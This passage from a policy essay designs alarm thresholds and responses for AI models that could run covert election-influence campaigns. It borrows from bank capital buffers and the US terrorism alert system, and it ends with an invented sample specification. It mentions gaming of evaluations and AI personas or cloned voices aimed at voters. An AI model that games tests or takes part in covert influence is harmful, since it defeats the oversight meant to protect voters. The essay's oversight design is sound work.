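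The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) links the buffer to the credit-to-GDP gap. The suggested buffer is zero when the gap is 2 percentage points or less, and rises linearly to 2.5 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets when the gap reaches 10 points. On a sliding scale, a small measurement error has only a small effect, whereas with a single threshold it can change the decision.

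Authorities have to calculate this figure and publish it regularly, but they don't have to follow it. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis say that the gap's role is "to inform, rather than dictate" the decision. The committee warns that it doesn't always work well. For example, the gap widens when the economy shrinks, even if nobody has borrowed more. Authorities should therefore check it against other signs, such as asset prices and surveys of lending conditions, and explain their decisions publicly.

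*The countercyclical capital buffer* (Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer, 2020) reviewed how 33 countries used this freedom and found that their decisions rarely matched the guide. Seven countries, including Ireland and the United Kingdom, required a buffer although their gaps were far below zero. Six others, including Germany and Sweden, set buffers lower than the guide suggested.

Part of the problem was that the guide's trend gives recent years more weight. A long lending boom therefore pulls the trend up, and the gap may stay negative for years afterwards. A trend alarm for AI could fail similarly. If the invented team recalculated its expected growth rate every quarter from the latest scores, a lasting acceleration would soon look normal. The team should keep that rate fixed between scheduled reviews.

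When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, the seven countries that had gone beyond the guide had a buffer to release. This is some evidence in favour of using judgement, but they were partly lucky, since the pandemic had nothing to do with excessive lending. The review can't show whether judgement generally produced better decisions than the guide would have.

Many authorities now require a buffer without waiting for a warning. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) lists at least 17 jurisdictions that have adopted or are adopting a buffer of 0.5 to 2 per cent for times when risks look normal. Their reasons include that danger is hard to spot in time and that shocks can come from outside the credit cycle. ESRB (2025), a joint announcement by the European Systemic Risk Board and the European Central Bank,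 counts 17 countries in the European Economic Area alone. Finadium's *ECB and ESRB urge “positive neutral” approach to countercyclical capital buffers* reports that the two bodies also suggest giving the credit-to-GDP gap less prominence in European law.

The guide's upper limit of 2.5 per cent may also have been too low. According to the Basel Committee, analysis by the Bank of England suggests that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5 to 5 per cent in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending. If the authorities had stopped at the guide's limit, their response would have been too weak even with a perfect warning.

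For influence, the equivalent of a permanent buffer is a set of precautions that don't depend on an alarm. An election authority could keep two things in place at all times: a tested way to report impersonation to platforms and a number voters can call to check a suspicious message. These inexpensive measures would help even against a model that every indicator had missed.

### The colour-coded terrorism alert

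The United States introduced a terrorism alert in March 2002 with five colour-coded levels, from green for low risk to red for severe. Shapiro and Cohen, political scientists at Stanford University, concluded in 2007 that it had failed because people didn't trust it.

The government had published no criteria for a "high" or "severe" risk, so outsiders couldn't judge whether a change was justified. From 2002 to mid-2007 the alert never fell below yellow, the middle level, and it rose to orange eight times. In February 2003 officials lowered it to yellow so that they could raise it when the Iraq war began without going to red. By August 2004, 40 per cent of Americans thought that increases were at least partly political. President Bush's approval rating rose by about 3 points on average after an increase. This doesn't prove manipulation, but it gave people a reason to suspect it.

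Responses weakened as well. Police in Phoenix put officers on twelve-hour shifts for the first orange alert but not for later ones. In polls from 2003, 73 per cent of people could name the current level, but only 9 per cent had changed their daily routine because of the alerts. Many had no idea what to do differently. Schneier's *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System* (2009) argued that an alert is ineffective if it frightens people without giving them anything to do. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004), an audit for Congress, found that federal agencies and states generally received neither specific information about the threat nor guidance on how to respond when the level rose to orange.

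In 2009 a government task force reviewed the system and was less critical of it than Shapiro and Cohen. Its main findings, reproduced by Security Debrief, were that the alert had worked reasonably well for institutions, many of which had prepared measures for each level, but poorly for the public. The members split equally over whether to keep the colours. They agreed that the level rose more easily than it fell, and wrote that "the escalators need to run both ways". They wanted the level to return to normal within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it higher. According to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009), co-chair William Webster said at the meeting that approved the report that the burden should be on those who wanted to keep an alert in place.

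The government abolished the colours in April 2011. The White House's *The New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011) describes the replacement, in which each alert summarises a particular threat, lists steps people can take and has an end date. Taylor's *USA transitions to National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011) explains that an alert expires automatically on that date, so there is no permanent blanket warning.

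The institutions' more successful experiences support agreeing on responses beforehand. Shapiro and Cohen recommended that the federal government negotiate the measures for each level with states and companies, because it mostly couldn't order them to act. An election authority has even less power over AI developers and platforms. Unless it has agreed with them on what an alarm means, it may be able to do little more than announce that the risk is "high".

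### Automatic action or a duty to explain

An automatic response is fast, and officials or executives can't easily talk themselves out of it. But it also reacts to every error in the measurement. If banks had automatically followed the credit guide, some would have had to raise capital in a recession just because the economy had shrunk.

Alternatively, an alarm can require authorities to review the evidence and explain their decision publicly. The colour-coded alert also relied on judgement, but it had no published guide, so nobody could tell whether officials were departing from their own rules. A bank regulator that departs from the credit guide has to explain its decision against a figure that everyone can see. Explaining can become routine, though, and a guide does little to restrain authorities if they depart from it nearly every time.

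Bank rules combine the two approaches. Authorities use judgement to set the capital buffer, but a bank that falls below it automatically faces limits on dividends and bonuses. Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer note that these limits can discourage banks from using the buffer even when they should. Automatic penalties for a high influence score could similarly discourage developers from testing thoroughly.

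The less burdensome steps could sensibly be automatic, with the more burdensome ones left to judgement, subject to a deadline. More testing would start as soon as one indicator went off. If two went off, access limits would take effect while a panel reviewed the evidence, and would stay in place until it published a decision, so that a developer couldn't avoid them by prolonging the review. Delaying a release would always require a decision with reasons, because it is the most burdensome step and a fault shared by several indicators could make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

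### Who runs the tests and who can overrule an alarm

The developer has to provide a version of the model that doesn't refuse, but an independent laboratory should run the final trial, to prevent the gaming described earlier. The people who decide on the response should be separate from both, so that nobody judges their own work.

Banking again offers models for who should decide. In 20 of the 33 countries that Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer reviewed, the central bank sets the buffer. In others, a committee, a regulator or the government sets it, often with advice from the central bank. The European Central Bank can propose a higher buffer than a national authority has chosen, but not a lower one. Likewise, a bank's home regulator can demand a higher buffer than the one set by the country where the bank lends, but not a lower one.

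Influence alarms could use the same one-way rule, with outside reviewers able to strengthen a response but not weaken it. Only the panel could overrule an alarm, and it would have to publish its reasons and the names of those who agreed. Reviewers might be too cautious, since they don't bear the consequences of a delay. Giving their additions a time limit of, say, 30 days would force the panel to confirm or reject them.

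### Changing the level and ending an alarm

A team may need to raise its alarm level, for instance because platforms have become better at finding fake accounts. The invented team applies a higher level only to models that nobody has tested yet, as in the compromise on Google DeepMind's provision for moving thresholds. It also gives three months' public notice of a higher level, while a lower level takes effect immediately.

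Bank buffers work the other way round. Authorities announce increases up to 12 months ahead and make cuts immediately, because banks need time to raise capital but need relief quickly in a crisis. Both arrangements delay the change that would do more harm if made suddenly.

Ending an alarm has received less thought than starting one, even in banking. Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer found that most countries said very little about when they would reduce their buffers. Hungary is an exception, with four conditions for a gradual reduction:

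1. Credit growth has slowed for three quarters in a row.
2. The benchmark buffer was already lower a year ago than the new rate would be.
3. The buffer rate has not risen in any of the past four quarters.
4. An index of financial stress has stayed below its threshold for three months.

The conditions guard against thinking that a danger has passed when it hasn't, and against lowering the buffer just before a crisis. The same errors are possible with influence. A quiet month could mean that a campaign has ended or that its organisers are waiting for polling day.

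Automatic end dates like those on the terrorism alerts suit only some of these alarms. A warning about cloned voices before an election can expire soon after the vote, because that threat has passed. A model's ability to persuade people doesn't fade in 15 days, so safeguards on the model should stay until there is evidence that the original score was wrong or that defences have improved.

Two new test scores below the alarm level would be reasonable evidence that the original score was wrong. In the invented example, a model with a true score of 56 would score below 50.9 by chance in one test out of ten, but it would do so in both of two independent tests only about once in a hundred. The second test should use different prompts and participants from the first, because a shared fault could affect both.

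### A sample specification

The hypothetical specification below, which the developer has agreed to in advance, covers the local alarm. The team treats the indicators' rates of 80 and 10 per cent as assumptions to check at each review.

Models A and B both scored 60, so each would immediately get more testing. If platforms then found that the number of accounts running on Model A had doubled, Model A would also get an outside review and tighter access. Model B would get only the extra testing unless a second indicator went off.

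| Item | Specification (all figures invented) |
|---|---|
| Harm | A covert campaign that uses AI to change the result of a town council election |
| Critical level | 65 on the index |
| Alarm level | 50.9 on the index, or 80 on any one component if a repeat test confirms it |
| Trend alarm | If the cumulative sum from automated tests exceeds 5, the next human trial takes place early |
| Confirming indicator: use and reach | Conversations about the election, or accounts running on the model, double within three months |
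| Confirming indicator: incidents | Three verified cases within three months of AI personas or cloned voices aimed at local voters |
| Check on the system | A survey after each election looks for public harm, but can't set off an alarm by itself |
| Any one indicator | Automatic: the laboratory tests again with new prompts, and the authority trains staff and warns platforms |
| Any two indicators | Automatic: the developer limits bulk accounts and automated political messages while outside reviewers examine the evidence |
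| All three indicators | The panel decides within 14 days whether the developer must delay its next release, after reviewers have looked for a shared fault |
| Time limit | Every response is ready within three months of the alarm |
| Tests | An independent laboratory tests every six months, before each major release and after major product changes |
| Overruling | Only a panel with no role in the release can weaken a response, and it publishes its reasons. Reviewers can strengthen one for up to 30 days |
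| Changing the level | A higher level applies only to untested models, after three months' notice. A lower one applies immediately |
| Standing down | Safeguards end after two independent tests below the alarm level, or when the panel publishes evidence of better defences, provided that neither confirming indicator has gone off for three months. Public warnings expire 14 days after the vote |
| Review date | 1 June 2027. If the panel misses it, the alarm level falls to 47.9, which allows for growth of 16 points a year, until the review takes place |
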